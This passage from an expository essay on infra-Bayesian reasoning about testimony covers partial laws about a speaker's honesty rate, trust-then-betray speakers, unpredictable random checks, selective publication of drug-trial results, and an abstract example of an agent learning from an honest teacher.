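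Between these extremes, the listener can learn a law such as "whatever the facts are, this speaker is honest at least 80 percent of the time". In the repeated bet on H, there are only four ways to respond to the two reports, so the listener can treat these responses as the arms of a bandit and use a method such as Exp3. If the law is true and the stakes stay the same, the average reward per round will eventually be at least about 0.34. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) instead gives a Bayesian analysis in which listeners reason about why somebody is telling them something. The infra-Bayesian listener doesn't have to explain the lies, so it can't get the explanation wrong. But knowing the speaker's motives can show when a lie is likely, and a law about the overall rate of honesty leaves this information out.

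Testimony is harder to handle when the stakes change. Suppose a speaker makes 20 claims, and the listener can bet on each one being true. The listener wins or loses 1 on each of the first 19 bets and 100 on the last. The speaker tells the truth the first 19 times. Two laws fit this record but lead to different choices on the last bet.

| Law | Takes the last bet? | Total if the last claim is false | Total if it is true |
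|---|---|---|---|
| each claim is true with probability at least 0.8, whatever came before | yes | −81 | 119 |
| at least 16 of the 20 claims are true | no | 19 | 19 |

Under the law about each claim, the last bet has a guaranteed expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so the listener takes it. A speaker who builds up trust in order to betray it breaks this law, but the listener sees no sign of that before the last claim. The law about the total allows four lies, and Murphy would make the last claim one of them. A listener who relies on that law declines the bet, which avoids the betrayal but misses a gain of 100 if the speaker is honest. The listener can't tell from the record which law to use, so the choice depends on the prior.

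The listener also can't check some claims before having to act on them. A speaker who knows which claims the listener will check can be honest about those and lie about the rest. Christiano raised the same difficulty about hostile hypotheses. Random checks help if the listener makes them after the speaker has committed to the claims. If the speaker can't predict the checks, the share of lies among the checked claims should be close to the share among all claims. An infra-Bayesian listener would need a law under which the speaker can't predict the checks, because the theory treats random number generators as part of the environment.

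Even a reader who checks every claim may be misled. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) studies when someone who passes on data can distort a decision-maker's long-run learning, even though every report consists of verifiable evidence and must meet certain standards. For example, a laboratory might run two independent trials of a drug each day and publish one result. If the drug works half the time and the laboratory publishes a success whenever it has one, 75 percent of the published results are successes. A reader who takes these as typical of all the trials will become more and more certain that the drug works 75 percent of the time.

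A more careful reader could use a law under which the laboratory picks one of the two results each day in an unknown way. If 75 percent of the published results are successes, the true success rate must be between about 50 percent (if the laboratory always prefers to publish successes) and 87 percent (if it always prefers failures). More reports make the 75 percent figure more precise but never narrow this range. The reader avoids false certainty, and can learn more only by finding out how the laboratory selects its results.

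### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Most of the tools in these examples come from economics and older work on imprecise probability. For testimony, infra-Bayesianism mainly adds a way to learn. The listener can start with many partial laws about a speaker and have regret bounds for whichever ones are true. Nobody has yet proved such bounds for a speaker who controls which claims the listener can check.

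The exchange about the honest teacher shows another use for partial laws. It used "incomplete hypotheses", an earlier version of the idea, which Appel and Kosoy say their theory supersedes. An agent called Alice answers Bob's yes-no questions, earning 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. Carol gives Alice some questions with their correct answers. Perfect honesty means that any answer Carol ever gives, even in the distant future, is correct. This property may be too hard to compute with, so Alice may be unable to learn it.

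Alice could instead learn the weaker law that if Bob asks a question Carol has already answered or will answer within the next 1,000 steps, Carol's answer is correct. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would also have to predict Bob's questions, which Alice may be unable to do, but this law doesn't have to predict them. If Alice combines the law with an accurate simulation of Carol, she can answer every such question.

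Another participant found this unsatisfying because Alice seems, from the outside, to be using a practical approximation to honesty, yet she can't form the idea of a perfectly honest Carol. The reply changed the example so that Bob and Carol both ask questions, let Alice answer, and then reveal the correct answer. Alice can then handle perfect honesty, because she only has to remember the answers she has heard. She can separately learn to simulate Carol and answer all of Carol's questions. Combining the two laws would still take too much computation, since Alice would have to work out what Carol will reveal later in order to answer Bob today. Carol is honest in every version of the example, and nobody in the exchange considered what Alice should do if Carol might be honest now and lie later.
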